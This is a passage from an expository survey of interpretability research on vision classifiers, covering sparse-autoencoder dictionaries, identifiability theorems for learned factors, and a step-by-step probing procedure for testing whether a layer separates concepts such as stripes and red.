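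The dictionary also split a known "double curve" channel, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. It returned one direction for each orientation, plus a third that still responded to both. In dictionaries with a stronger penalty, this third direction weakened and the other two strengthened. This trend is consistent with Gorton's suspicion that the double-curve direction was a failure of the autoencoder. But the researcher chooses the penalty strength λ, and nothing in the network determines which value is right.

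Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation for each direction, which avoids judging a direction by its top images alone. Gorton presents examples without testing channels systematically, and so doesn't report what share of channels the dictionary improved. Some of the splits also separate related things. For instance, the dictionary split a channel for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-boundary detector.

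The missing curve detectors need not be extra concepts either. Suppose one channel's response to a curve at angle θ is cos θ and another's is cos(θ − 60°). Their sum is 1.73 cos(θ − 30°), which peaks halfway between their preferred angles. A dictionary could therefore fill a gap by adding two neighbouring channels. The result would be more surprising if the new detectors relied mainly on channels that have no curve preference of their own. Gorton did find that some previously unexplained channels help to represent interpretable directions.

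### Dictionaries across branches

From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained dictionaries on single branches, assuming that each feature would be confined to one. Later dictionaries trained on all of mixed3b showed that many directions combine channels from several branches. Even the most concentrated direction had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5×5 filters. The directions a dictionary contains therefore depend on which channels the researcher includes.

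In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 directions per channel. These autoencoders keep only the 32 largest amounts for each activation vector and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. In mixed4b, directions that relied heavily on the 5×5 branch detected animals facing left or right, or standing on one side of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, directions that relied on this branch detected particular species. Colour directions in mixed4d relied heavily on a branch with 1×1 filters.

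Bozoukov also traced a path through three layers by removing a direction's activation and finding what changed most in the next layer. Directions for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b fed one for animal faces in mixed4c, which fed directions for dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. This is better evidence that the network uses these directions than a row of pictures would be, but it covers only a handful of directions out of thousands.

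Bozoukov counts the mixed4c direction as specialised because the 5×5 branch accounts for about 40% of its length. That share should also be compared with the share for a random direction, which would be about 35%, because the branch supplies 64 of the layer's 512 channels and √(64/512) ≈ 0.35.

### Untrained networks and repeated runs

Sparse autoencoders have not always beaten simpler methods. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared several ways of finding directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each direction using an automated measure of how similar its top five images were. Directions from k-means clustering scored higher than both the layer's 256 channels and the directions from a sparse autoencoder.

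The clusters also did better than channels in a second test, where the judge had to decide which of two images activated a direction more strongly. They stayed ahead even when the images came from the middle of the activation range instead of the top.

However, Klindt and colleagues found that clusters were more interpretable than channels in untrained networks too, so clustering can produce more interpretable directions without any learned structure. The gap was largest when the judge compared images by colour alone. Random filters also respond to colour, which may explain part of the gap before training. To credit training with the result, one would have to show that the gap grows as the network learns.

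Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no difference to the scores. If the layer contained a definite number of concepts, one might expect the scores to fall when clusters merged distinct concepts or split single ones. Because the scores stayed the same, they don't indicate what that number would be.

Another check is to train the same autoencoder again and compare the directions. Bağcı and colleagues did this three times for each of several designs, using the same DINOv2 activations but different random starting weights. They paired the directions from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible. The average cosine was 0.13 for the standard design, 0.59 for one called BatchTopK and 0.87 for one built to be stable. Two sets of random directions of the same size would also score about 0.13, so directions from the standard autoencoders matched about as well as random ones.

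If two runs decompose the same activations into different directions, at least one of the dictionaries is not a list of the network's own concepts. Agreement between runs would not prove that a dictionary is such a list, because a method can produce the same wrong directions every time. PCA gave identical directions in every run, but its full set of axes was harder to interpret than the original channels. The figures also come from a transformer, and convolutional layers may behave differently.

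### How a dictionary can invent or lose concepts

The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder can favor adding directions that the network doesn't need. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to a two-channel layer and red adds (0, 1), so each concept has its own channel and nothing is in superposition. A striped and red image gives (1, 1). With one dictionary direction per concept, the amounts are 1 and 1, and the penalty, λ times their sum, is 2λ. Adding a direction for "striped and red", (0.71, 0.71), allows the same activation to be reconstructed with a single amount of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ.

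If striped red images are common, training favours an extra direction for stripes and red together. The dictionary then has three entries for two concepts, and its "stripes" entry stays at zero on striped images that are also red. Reconstruction error is zero with or without this extra entry, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

Dictionaries can also miss concepts that are there. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume, as in the toy models, that a layer turns the concepts' true amounts x into activations Wx. They analyse a simplified autoencoder that has no constants or penalty and uses the same weights to read and to rebuild the activations. If the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they prove that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. The amounts it returns are then

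ReLU(WᵀWx)

The amounts an autoencoder returns can be wrong even when its directions are right. In one example, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and are present in the amounts 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activations are (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These amounts reproduce the activations exactly, but they understate the second concept, which is the strongest, by 80% and omit the third.

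The amounts 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activations as the true amounts, so neither the autoencoder nor the layers above can distinguish the two sets. In the earlier example with three colours at 120 degrees, however, the error can come from the autoencoder itself, because a better decoder could recover the green that it misses.

Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear if the concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together. If the dictionary also has exactly as many entries as there are concepts, the true directions are the only solution, apart from their order. Both conditions are hard to check in a convolutional layer, because nobody knows how many concepts there are or how often they occur together. For more common concepts, Cui and colleagues propose giving the most mixed channels less weight in the reconstruction error, which improved the dictionaries in their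 experiments.

### What sets the number of directions

Several of these studies end up with more directions than channels in a convolutional layer. In each case, the researchers chose the number.

| Study | Network | Directions per channel | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.5 to 2 | Number of clusters |
| Gorton | InceptionV1, early layers | 2 to 8 | Width of the dictionary |
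| Bozoukov | InceptionV1, middle layers | 16 | Width of the dictionary |
| Bağcı and colleagues | ConvNeXtV2 | About 8 | Clustering settings, matched to the dictionaries |

None of these results shows that a convolutional layer has more usable directions than channels, because none of the studies tested whether that many directions represent independent concepts the network uses. Bozoukov's path through three layers comes closest to testing use, but it involves only a few directions per layer, and in a layer with 512 channels those could all be at right angles to each other.

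## What training can recover in theory

An analyst who splits a layer into directions can rarely check whether they are correct, because nobody knows which properties the network stores. Theorists instead assume a known set of factors (quantities that vary between images, such as redness or stripe width), describe how these produce images and labels, and work out what a perfectly trained network must contain. The factors are identifiable if every perfectly trained network represents them in the same way, up to a simple transformation.

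### Levels of recovery

Let z be the list of true factors that generate an image, and let h(z) be a layer's activations for that image. Each type of guarantee leaves a different transformation between z and h(z) undetermined.

| Undetermined | Form of the activations | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth, invertible distortion | h(z) = φ(z) | Readable |
| Any invertible linear mixing | h(z) = Az | Linear and separate |
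| Order and scale | each channel is one factor times a constant | Channel-aligned |

For example, a layer that stores redness z₁ and stripes z₂ as (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) distorts them without losing information. A classifier with a curved boundary can still detect stripes, but no weighted sum of the two channels gives z₂.

With linear mixing, the columns of A are the encoding directions. Each row of its inverse is a readout that recovers one factor and is unaffected by the others, like (1, −0.75) for stripes in the two-channel example. This level therefore supports the looser form of the claim that concepts have separate directions. The directions are perpendicular only if A is a rotation, up to the lengths of its columns.

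### Images without labels

Suppose two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered at zero. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the two new quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes both original factors. A process that generates images from the original factors could generate the same images from the rotated ones by first undoing the rotation, so no method that uses only the images can determine which pair is the true one.

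Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many invertible re-descriptions that keep the same distribution but make every new factor depend on every old one. This includes factors whose distribution changes under rotation. For example, we can convert each uniformly distributed factor to a bell curve, rotate the converted factors together and convert back.

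The theorem allows any process for generating images, but real images may have structure that a method could exploit only if its assumptions match that structure. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The random starting weights and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors.

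### What class labels add

Labels supply some of the missing information, because the distribution of the factors varies by class. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that this information can rule out curved distortions.

In their model, z is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its images scatter around that centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. No two values of z produce the same image. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of any two classes, a and b:

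log [p(a | z) / p(b | z)] = κ (v_a − v_b) · z

The network computes its class scores from the layer with weights w_a, w_b and so on, so its own log ratio is (w_a − w_b) · h(z). Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. At the optimum, therefore,

(w_a − w_b) · h(z) = κ (v_a − v_b) · z for every pair of classes

Each pair of classes gives a linear equation connecting the activations to the factors. These equations imply that h(z) is a linear function of z if the layer has d channels and the differences between class centres span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes.

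The labels still don't determine the rotation, because the classifier's weights can compensate for a rotation, as the rotation tests showed. This theorem therefore supports the linear and separate claims but gives no reason to expect one factor per channel.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the result in simulations with 1,000 samples and 100 classes. A linear readout explained 99.8% of the variance with five factors, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20. With five factors and much tighter clusters, it explained 65.5%. The theorem's assumptions about the data held in all these cases, so the shortfall must come from limited data or imperfect training.

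They also trained a ResNet18 with a 512-channel final layer to recognise the type of object in several collections of simple images. Linear readouts then predicted factors such as size and position, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.99. For object size in one collection, the correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the raw pixels.

This is good evidence that the factors are linearly readable, but the theorem doesn't explain why they are. One of the collections, dSprites, has only three classes, so the equations above can fix at most two mixtures of factors. Yet the readouts recovered scale and both coordinates of position. Much of this information may have survived without training organising the layer around it, as in the random networks described in the first section. An untrained ResNet18 would have been a useful baseline.

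Reizinger and colleagues included untrained networks in a test on ImageNet photographs. Linear readouts from a trained ResNet-50 did significantly better than chance at predicting most of the properties that annotators had marked. Some of these properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, were also readable from untrained networks and raw pixels.

### How many channels the labels require

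Zhou and Klindt allow the number of channels, m, to differ from the number of factors, n. They assume that the true label probabilities are log-linear in the factors:

p(y | z) = softmax(W\*z)

Each row of W\* holds one class's weights on the factors, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The effective number of factors, n′, is the rank of W\* after subtracting the average row from every row. This is the number of independent weighted sums of factors that affect the labels. Suppose the rows for two classes are (1, 2) and (3, 2). The second factor changes both scores equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting the average row leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so n′ is 1.

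If the layer has at least n′ channels, every encoder that minimises the loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0

where U holds the network's own classifier weights. The part that affects the class scores, Az, is linear in the factors. The remainder, ν(z), can be any continuous function, because the classifier ignores it.

A ReLU layer shows why the remainder matters. Suppose a factor z can be positive or negative, and two channels store ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Neither channel is linear in z, but ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) is exactly z. If the classifier uses only this difference, then Az is (z/2, −z/2) and the remainder ν(z) is (|z|/2, |z|/2). A probe restricted to the directions the classifier uses would measure a linear function of z, while a probe on either channel alone would measure a nonlinear one.

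The theorem also guarantees less than its wording suggests, because it ensures a separate readout for every factor only if n′ equals n. For example, if n is larger than n′ and the labels depend on z₁ and z₂ only through their sum, the layer must store the sum, but it need not have a readout for z₁ that ignores z₂.

With fewer than n′ channels, the best encoder is non-linear except in special cases. A linear encoder with too few channels gives the same activations to some images whose label probabilities differ, and a non-linear encoder can reduce the resulting errors. In a simulation with n′ = 8 and 64 classes, Zhou and Klindt compared a linear encoder with a small non-linear network, using layers of two to ten channels. Below eight channels, the non-linear encoder's predictions were always closer to the true label probabilities. With eight or more, both encoders matched those probabilities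 almost exactly.

In the toy models of superposition, the step that compressed concepts into fewer dimensions was linear by design. The new theorem is compatible with linear superposition if a layer has fewer channels than factors but at least n′ channels. If the labels depend on more than m independent mixtures, a perfectly trained classifier should encode the factors nonlinearly. The theorem does not specify how nonlinear the encoding would be, and slight nonlinearity might leave ordinary probes almost as accurate.

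For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, n′ is at most 999, because subtracting the average row makes the rows add up to zero. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, which is enough for any possible n′. A ResNet-18 has 512, which is enough only if n′ is 512 or less. The true value of n′ is unknown, and it could be far below 999 if, for example, all the dog breeds differ along a few shared factors.

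Having few classes makes the condition easy to meet but weakens the guarantee. A network trained on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 needs at most nine channels, but the theorem then guarantees at most nine mixtures of factors, not a direction for each of a hundred textures and parts.

### One factor per channel

Zhou and Klindt then ask when training should also align the factors with the channels. An earlier section explained that a ReLU singles out the channel axes, but not why training would place concepts there. Their answer needs several further assumptions:

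- There are exactly as many channels as factors, and the labels depend on all of them (m = n = n′).
- The factors are never negative, and within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare.
- The classes are equally common, and the spread of the factors, measured by entropy, is the same in every class.
- Activations are never negative. Among the solutions with the lowest loss and a fixed amount of variation within classes, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation, or "energy".

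Under these conditions, each channel is one factor multiplied by a positive constant. The reason is that mixing costs energy. Consider a channel that computes az₁ + bz₂, where both factors are independent, exponential and have mean 1. Its variance is a² + b², and its average squared value is

2a² + 2b² + 2ab

Neither a nor b can be negative, because each factor can occur alone and a negative coefficient would then produce a negative activation. The term 2ab is therefore zero or positive. A channel devoted to one factor (a = 1, b = 0) has an energy of 2, while an equal mixture with the same variance (a = b = 0.71) has an energy of 3. A 45-degree rotation would also need a channel that computes (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which is negative whenever z₂ is larger than z₁.

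Zhou and Klindt measure alignment with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each channel with a different factor to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. In simulations with five factors and five ReLU channels, alignment was slow, and only three of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million training steps. With a moderately strong penalty on large weights, all 10 did, and the median final MCC was 0.987.

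They then broke the assumptions one at a time, keeping the penalty in place. Making the factors within a class fairly strongly correlated (0.5) lowered the MCC only to 0.968. Allowing negative factors lowered it much further, to 0.770 when a tenth of the values had their signs flipped and to 0.049 when half did. Removing the ReLU left the MCC at 0.968. In this small simulation, non-negative factors mattered much more than non-negative activations once the weights were penalised, which one would not expect from the theorem alone.

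Exact capacity is the hardest of these conditions to apply to a real network. The theorem does not cover a layer with 2,048 channels and 300 relevant factors. In such a layer, the remainder ν(z) could mix several factors in one channel.

### Sparse factors in mixed channels

When there are more factors than channels, no linear readout can recover them all, but a nonlinear decoder may still do so if few factors are present at once. Zhou and Klindt assume that the labels depend on the factors z only through a compressed version, A\*z, with n′ entries. They also assume that at most k factors are non-zero in any image and that any 2k columns of A\* are linearly independent.

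If the layer has at least n′ channels, the best encoder merges exactly the same sets of factors as A\* does. Two different lists of factors with at most k non-zero entries differ in at most 2k places, so A cannot map them to the same activations. The true list is then the only one with at most k non-zero entries that solves

Az = the part of the activations that the classifier uses

In the section on superposition, three colours had directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of those directions are independent, but all three are not, so the theorem's condition holds only for images with one colour. Red and green together give the same activations as a negative amount of blue. A decoder restricted to non-negative amounts can rule out the negative blue, which is why it could handle two colours in the earlier example. In general, the theorem requires k to be at most half of n′.

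The theorem shows that the activations determine the factors if A is known, but an analyst normally has to learn A as well. In simulations with 16 factors and eight channels, a sparse decoder given the directions recovered the factors almost perfectly when one to three were present. An ordinary linear readout explained about half the variance, the most a linear method can explain with 16 factors in eight dimensions. Dictionary learning, which had to learn the directions, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one factor present and did much worse with more. The encoder in this test received the factors directly, so it did not have to extract them from images.

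### Interpretable units in different networks

If different networks recover the same factors in single channels, each of those channels should have a counterpart in the other networks. The true factors behind photographs are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt used interpretability as a stand-in. They measured it with the machine interpretability score from *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). The score automates a test in which people see example images for a unit and predict which of two new images will activate it more strongly.

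In a comparison of VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, the more interpretable units in one network tended to have closer matches in another. A unit's match was the unit in the other network with which it had the strongest correlation, positive or negative, across the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The tendency held for all 12 ordered pairs of networks.

The consistency is encouraging, but recovery of shared factors is not the only explanation. A unit that responds to one ImageNet class would be easy to interpret and would probably have a counterpart in any network trained on the same classes, while a unit with weak or erratic activations would score poorly on both measures. The test also goes beyond the theorems, because another hidden layer lies between the VGG-19 layer and the class scores, and one of the transformers, DINOv2, learned without class labels. Comparing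 units that are equally selective for ImageNet classes would show whether interpretability predicts a match beyond the effect of shared labels.

More channels do not seem to be enough to make units interpretable. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret units from nine networks and found no benefit from larger models or larger training sets. The newest models appeared less interpretable than older ones.

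### Finding the directions without concept labels

If a network stores its concepts as a linear mixture, its activation vector is e = Dz, where z contains the concept values and D is the mixing matrix. To recover the concepts without labels, an analyst must find a matrix M that undoes the mixing, so that each entry of Me is one concept, up to order and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) works out when two classical methods succeed.

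PCA recovers the concepts if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions of equal length. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. It allows the concepts' directions to be at any angle to each other, as long as they are linearly independent, but it requires the concepts to be statistically independent and at most one of them to be normally distributed.

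Both methods fail when concepts are correlated. Suppose stripes and red have perpendicular directions, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.6. PCA must return uncorrelated directions, so it returns the mixtures "stripes plus red" and "stripes minus red", with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Any other non-zero correlation would give the same two mixtures.

Leemann and colleagues propose using how concepts affect pixels instead of the statistics of the concepts. Their disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that small changes in different concepts affect different pixels, as changes to the colour of a bird's wing and beak do. It searches for directions whose gradients highlight separate parts of the image. A related method, independent mechanism analysis, allows the affected pixels to overlap but requires the effects to be perpendicular. Both methods can provably recover correlated concepts,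 provided the network also does not respond to image changes that the concepts do not cause.

The experiments used images of 3D shapes with six known factors. The alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each direction predicts exactly one factor and each factor is predicted by exactly one direction. The largest gain from DMA was 29%, from 0.497 to 0.641, when the colours of the floor and background were correlated. The model in that test was a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, not a classifier.

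They also trained a convolutional classifier with a six-channel layer on eight classes defined by four of the six factors. The table shows the alignment for three levels of correlation between floor and background colour.

| Directions | Strongest correlation tested | Weaker correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
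| ICA | 0.409 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| DMA | 0.435 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

Without the correlation, ICA more than doubled the alignment achieved by the original channels. Since ICA only re-mixes the channels linearly, the layer must have held much of the information about individual factors in a linear form that didn't match its axes. We would expect this from the theorem about class labels. With the correlation, even the best method stayed below 0.44. Part of the shortfall may come from the two factors that did not define the classes, because representing them cleanly would have done little to improve classification.

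*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a single method for deriving such guarantees. Each way of re-describing the concepts produces new concepts and a new mixing. It is a rival to the original description only if the new concepts still satisfy the assumptions about concepts and the new mixing still satisfies the assumptions about mixing. The concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if every rival only reorders or rescales them.

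| Assumption about concepts | Assumption about mixing | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Any invertible function | Many distortions, including curved ones |
| Independent | Linear and invertible | Rotations, if the concepts follow bell curves |
| Independent, at most one follows a bell curve | Linear and invertible | Order and scale |
| At most s present at once | Linear, any 2s directions independent | Order and scale |

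The last row describes an idealised sparse autoencoder. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the condition on directions, so the guarantee does not cover them. The extra "striped and red" direction in the previous section is a weighted sum of two others, so the three are dependent and violate the condition whenever two concepts can be present together. An analyst can look for such sums in a finished dictionary.

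The guarantee also requires every combination of up to s concepts to have some chance of occurring, which is doubtful for photographs. In a real network, probably no model that satisfies the assumptions fits the activations exactly, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens in that case.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorems about classifiers describe the global optimum, with unlimited data and an encoder that can compute any continuous function. The simulation with 20 factors shows how far ordinary training can fall short even when the data fit the theory. A real classifier may have no optimum, because if it classifies every training image correctly and each image has a single label, training can always reduce the loss a little more by enlarging the class scores.

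The theorems also apply only to the layer that feeds the final linear classifier. Most of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from convolutional layers further from the output, such as AlexNet's conv5. Two hidden layers separate conv5 from the class scores and can transform its activations non-linearly, so the proofs don't imply that conv5 is linear in the factors.

Another assumption is that the image determines every factor. This fails if, for example, a hedge hides a car's wheels, because no encoder can then recover the type of wheel from the photograph.

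The log-linear model of labels is harder to judge because it relies on ambiguous images. In the earlier example from Crabbé and van der Schaar, a layer classified tigers, zebras, lions and cows correctly but had no direction for stripes. Suppose the true scores depend on stripes, s, and on being a predator, c: s + c for tiger, s − c for zebra, c − s for lion and −s − c for cow. An image with s = 1 and c = 0 is equally likely to be a tiger or a zebra, and less likely to be a lion or a cow. The layer cannot represent this image because it places tigers and zebras at opposite points. Their scores can tie only at zero, and then the lion or the cow scores at least as high.

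Enough ambiguous images like this would push training towards a layer with a direction for stripes. If every image clearly shows one animal, both layers classify equally well, so this argument does not show that training would favour either. ImageNet contains some ambiguous photographs, but each has only one label, and nobody has measured whether they are common enough to have this effect.

The factors in the theorems need not be the concepts people name. A layer could store an object's size perfectly along one direction, but "medium-sized" would still fail the linear test because detecting it takes two thresholds.

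## How to test the assumption on a given network

An analyst can measure whether one layer of a given network separates two particular concepts, which these theorems don't settle. Which claim to test depends on the intended use. Finding striped images in a collection requires only the linear claim to hold. Reading a concept vector as evidence that a class depends on stripes, rather than on something else the vector responds to, requires the separate claim. Naming individual channels requires the channel-aligned claim. The procedure below tests one layer with one pair of concepts, stripes and red, and an analyst can repeat it for every pair that matters to the decision.

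### Building the images

The test needs four groups with the same number of images: plain, striped only, red only, and both striped and red. Shape, size, position, background and lighting should vary in the same way in all four groups, so that none of them predicts either concept. A program that renders simple objects, like those in the Elements dataset, can produce such images.

About 200 test images per group are enough to detect a moderate response to the wrong concept. Suppose stripes raise a readout by 1, and the readout has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/200) = 0.03, so a 0.1 response to red would be more than three standard errors from zero.

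Some combinations of properties should appear only in the test images. Otherwise a flexible probe could learn "striped square on the left" and "striped circle on the right" as separate items without learning what striped images have in common. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, trained linear probes on 10% of all combinations of properties such as shape, size and position, and tested them on combinations left out of training. In the stripes test, the analyst could reserve all striped triangles and all red squares for testing.

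### Best channel, linear probe and non-linear probe

Next, the analyst scores how well the single best channel, a linear probe and a small non-linear probe each detect stripes. If the non-linear probe succeeds where the linear one fails, that counts against the claim that the network represents stripes as a direction. A linear probe that far outperforms the best channel is evidence that the direction doesn't line up with a single channel.

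The correlation between a detector's output and the label is a suitable score for all three. It passed both of the checks that Oikarinen and colleagues ran with damaged labels. Accuracy and AUC did not, mainly because they barely change in response to false labels when a concept is rare. This problem matters little when the groups are balanced, but using correlation from the start makes the results comparable with later tests on photographs.

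The analyst should choose the best channel on one set of images and score it on another, because among 512 channels that carry no information about stripes, the best one will show a correlation of about 0.16 on 400 images by luck alone.

A single non-linear probe may also be too weak or too strong. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) trains probes of increasing capacity and plots the error of each. If the error keeps falling beyond the linear probe, the layer contains information that a linear readout misses.

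### The cross-effect table

To measure entanglement, the analyst fits a readout for stripes using only images without red, freezes its weights and applies it to images with red. Write m(s, r) for its average output, where s is 1 if stripes are present and 0 if not, and r does the same for red. The cross-effect of red on the stripes readout is

X = [m(0, 1) − m(0, 0)] / [m(1, 0) − m(0, 0)]

The value is 0 if adding red doesn't change the readout, and 1 if adding red raises it as much as adding stripes does. In a table with one row per readout and one column per added concept, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are cross-effects.

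In the two-channel example from the first section, with equal noise in both channels, this procedure produces the readout (1, 0) and a cross-effect of 0.6. With such noise, the cross-effect is zero only if the two concepts' encoding directions are perpendicular, so this first table tests the strict form of the separate claim. Uselis and colleagues prove a similar result for concepts that are either present or absent. Their theorem assumes that linear readouts classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset of combinations they were trained on. Under these assumptions, each activation vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and the changes that different concepts make must be perpendicular.

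A large cross-effect does not refute the looser form, because nothing in the training images required the readout to be insensitive to red. The analyst therefore fits a second readout on images from all four groups. In the two-channel example, this readout approaches (1, −0.75) when noise is low, and the cross-effect approaches zero. If the cross-effect stays large with plenty of training images, the layer probably has no usable linear readout of stripes that is insensitive to red. Least squares, with 0 and 1 as targets, is a good way to fit the second readout because it penalises any change in the output with red, whereas a classifier's loss barely responds to changes that stay far from the threshold.

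Another useful comparison is between m(1, 1) − m(1, 0) and m(0, 1) − m(0, 0). If they differ, the effect of red depends on whether stripes are present. Uselis and colleagues tested this kind of additivity across whole activation vectors. They gave each value of each property its own vector and measured the share of variance that sums of these vectors explained within the directions their probes used. The share was 0.4 to 0.6 in pretrained encoders and 0.12 to 0.42 in an untrained one. The encoders came from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, which learn from captions or without labels, so the figures may not carry over to classifiers.

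### Rotation, intervention and controls

To test alignment with the channels, the analyst rotates the layer's axes at random, as in Network Dissection, and scores the best new axis. Repeating this for ten rotations shows roughly how much the score varies. If the linear probe's penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, the probe should score the same after every rotation, so a change in its score suggests a bug in the code.

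To test whether later layers also separate the concepts, the analyst then removes stripes from the activations, using both the second readout and the encoding direction. The analyst records how scores change for classes that should depend on stripes and for classes that should depend only on red. The edited activations should stay within the range that real images produce.

Each control rules out a different explanation:

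- An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of each score comes without any learning. Several sets of random weights are better than one.
- Probes fitted to shuffled concept labels should score near zero on new images. If they don't, the training and test images probably overlap.
- Random directions show how large a cross-effect or a change in class scores can be when the direction has no connection to either concept. Random directions may barely respond to stripes, which would inflate X, so it is better to compare their responses in standard deviations.

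A control that takes more compute is a network trained on photographs with shuffled class labels. It gets the same amount of training as the real network but cannot learn what the classes look like.

### A worked pair

All numbers in this example are invented. An analyst tests a 512-channel layer and obtains these correlations with the label "striped" on held-out combinations:

| Detector | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled concept labels |
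|---|---|---|---|
| Best channel | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Best axis after rotation | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Linear probe, all four groups | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Non-linear probe, all four groups | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The average outputs of the linear readouts are as follows:

| Readout | Plain | Striped | Red | Striped and red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, from images without red | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
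| Stripes, from all four groups | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Red, from images without stripes | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Red, from all four groups | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.01 |

If the first readout has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group, a threshold of 0.5 makes it 98% accurate on images without red, but it labels 42% of the red images without stripes as striped. Its correlation with the label over all four groups is still 0.83, so we would have missed the problem if we had looked only at a single score. The second readout, with a standard deviation of 0.26, mislabels 4% of those images.

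The cross-effects in the first and third rows, 0.45 and 0.20, differ because each is measured relative to the effect of the readout's own concept, and red changes the activations more than stripes do. If the noise is equal in all directions, the product of the cross-effects is the squared cosine between the two encoding directions, so the cosine here is √(0.45 × 0.20) = 0.3.

Finally, the analyst removes stripes from the activations of ordinary photographs. Accuracy on "zebra" falls from 90% to 52%, while accuracy on "fire engine" falls from 88% to 87%. Edits of the same size along random directions lower accuracy on each class by about one percentage point.

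The readable, linear and separate claims hold for this pair, although the directions are not perpendicular. Stripes are not aligned with a channel, because the best channel detects them much less well than the linear probe does. It still detects them better than the best rotated axis, so the channels have some advantage over rotated axes.

### What each outcome would show

The table assumes scores on held-out combinations that clearly exceed the controls.

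| Outcome | Readable | Linear | Separate | Channel-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe detects the concept | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Only the non-linear probe works | For | Against | Against | Against |
| The linear probe works, but the readout from all four groups still responds to the other concept | For | For | Against | Against |
| The readout from all four groups ignores the other concept, but the one fitted without it does not | For | For | For, but probably not perpendicular | Undecided |
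| Both readouts ignore the other concept | For | For | For, perhaps perpendicular | Undecided |
| One channel matches the linear probe, has no cross-effect and beats every rotated axis | For | For | For | For |

The entries marked "against" are less certain than those marked "for", because a probe can fail for lack of training images. A simple safeguard is to double the training set and check whether the score still rises. Each "for" entry applies only to the concepts tested, so a channel that passes when tested on stripes and red could still respond to fur.

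If an untrained network does equally well, the claim may still be true of the trained network, but training does not explain it. The table has no row for the intervention because all four claims are about what the layer contains, and a layer can represent stripes and red along separate directions even if the next layer mixes them.

### Number and proportion in images of dots

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, applied much of this design to real networks. They used 18,000 images of white and black dots. The two concepts were the total number of dots, from 1 to 30, and the proportion that were white. They controlled dot size, total area or spatial extent in different sets of images. They compared untrained and pretrained versions of 12 architectures, five of them convolutional.

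One way to measure the angle between number and proportion is to average the activations for each number of dots over all proportions, and then find the one or two directions along which these averages vary most. The directions for proportion are found the same way, by averaging over all numbers of dots. The angle is the smallest one between any direction for number and any direction for proportion.

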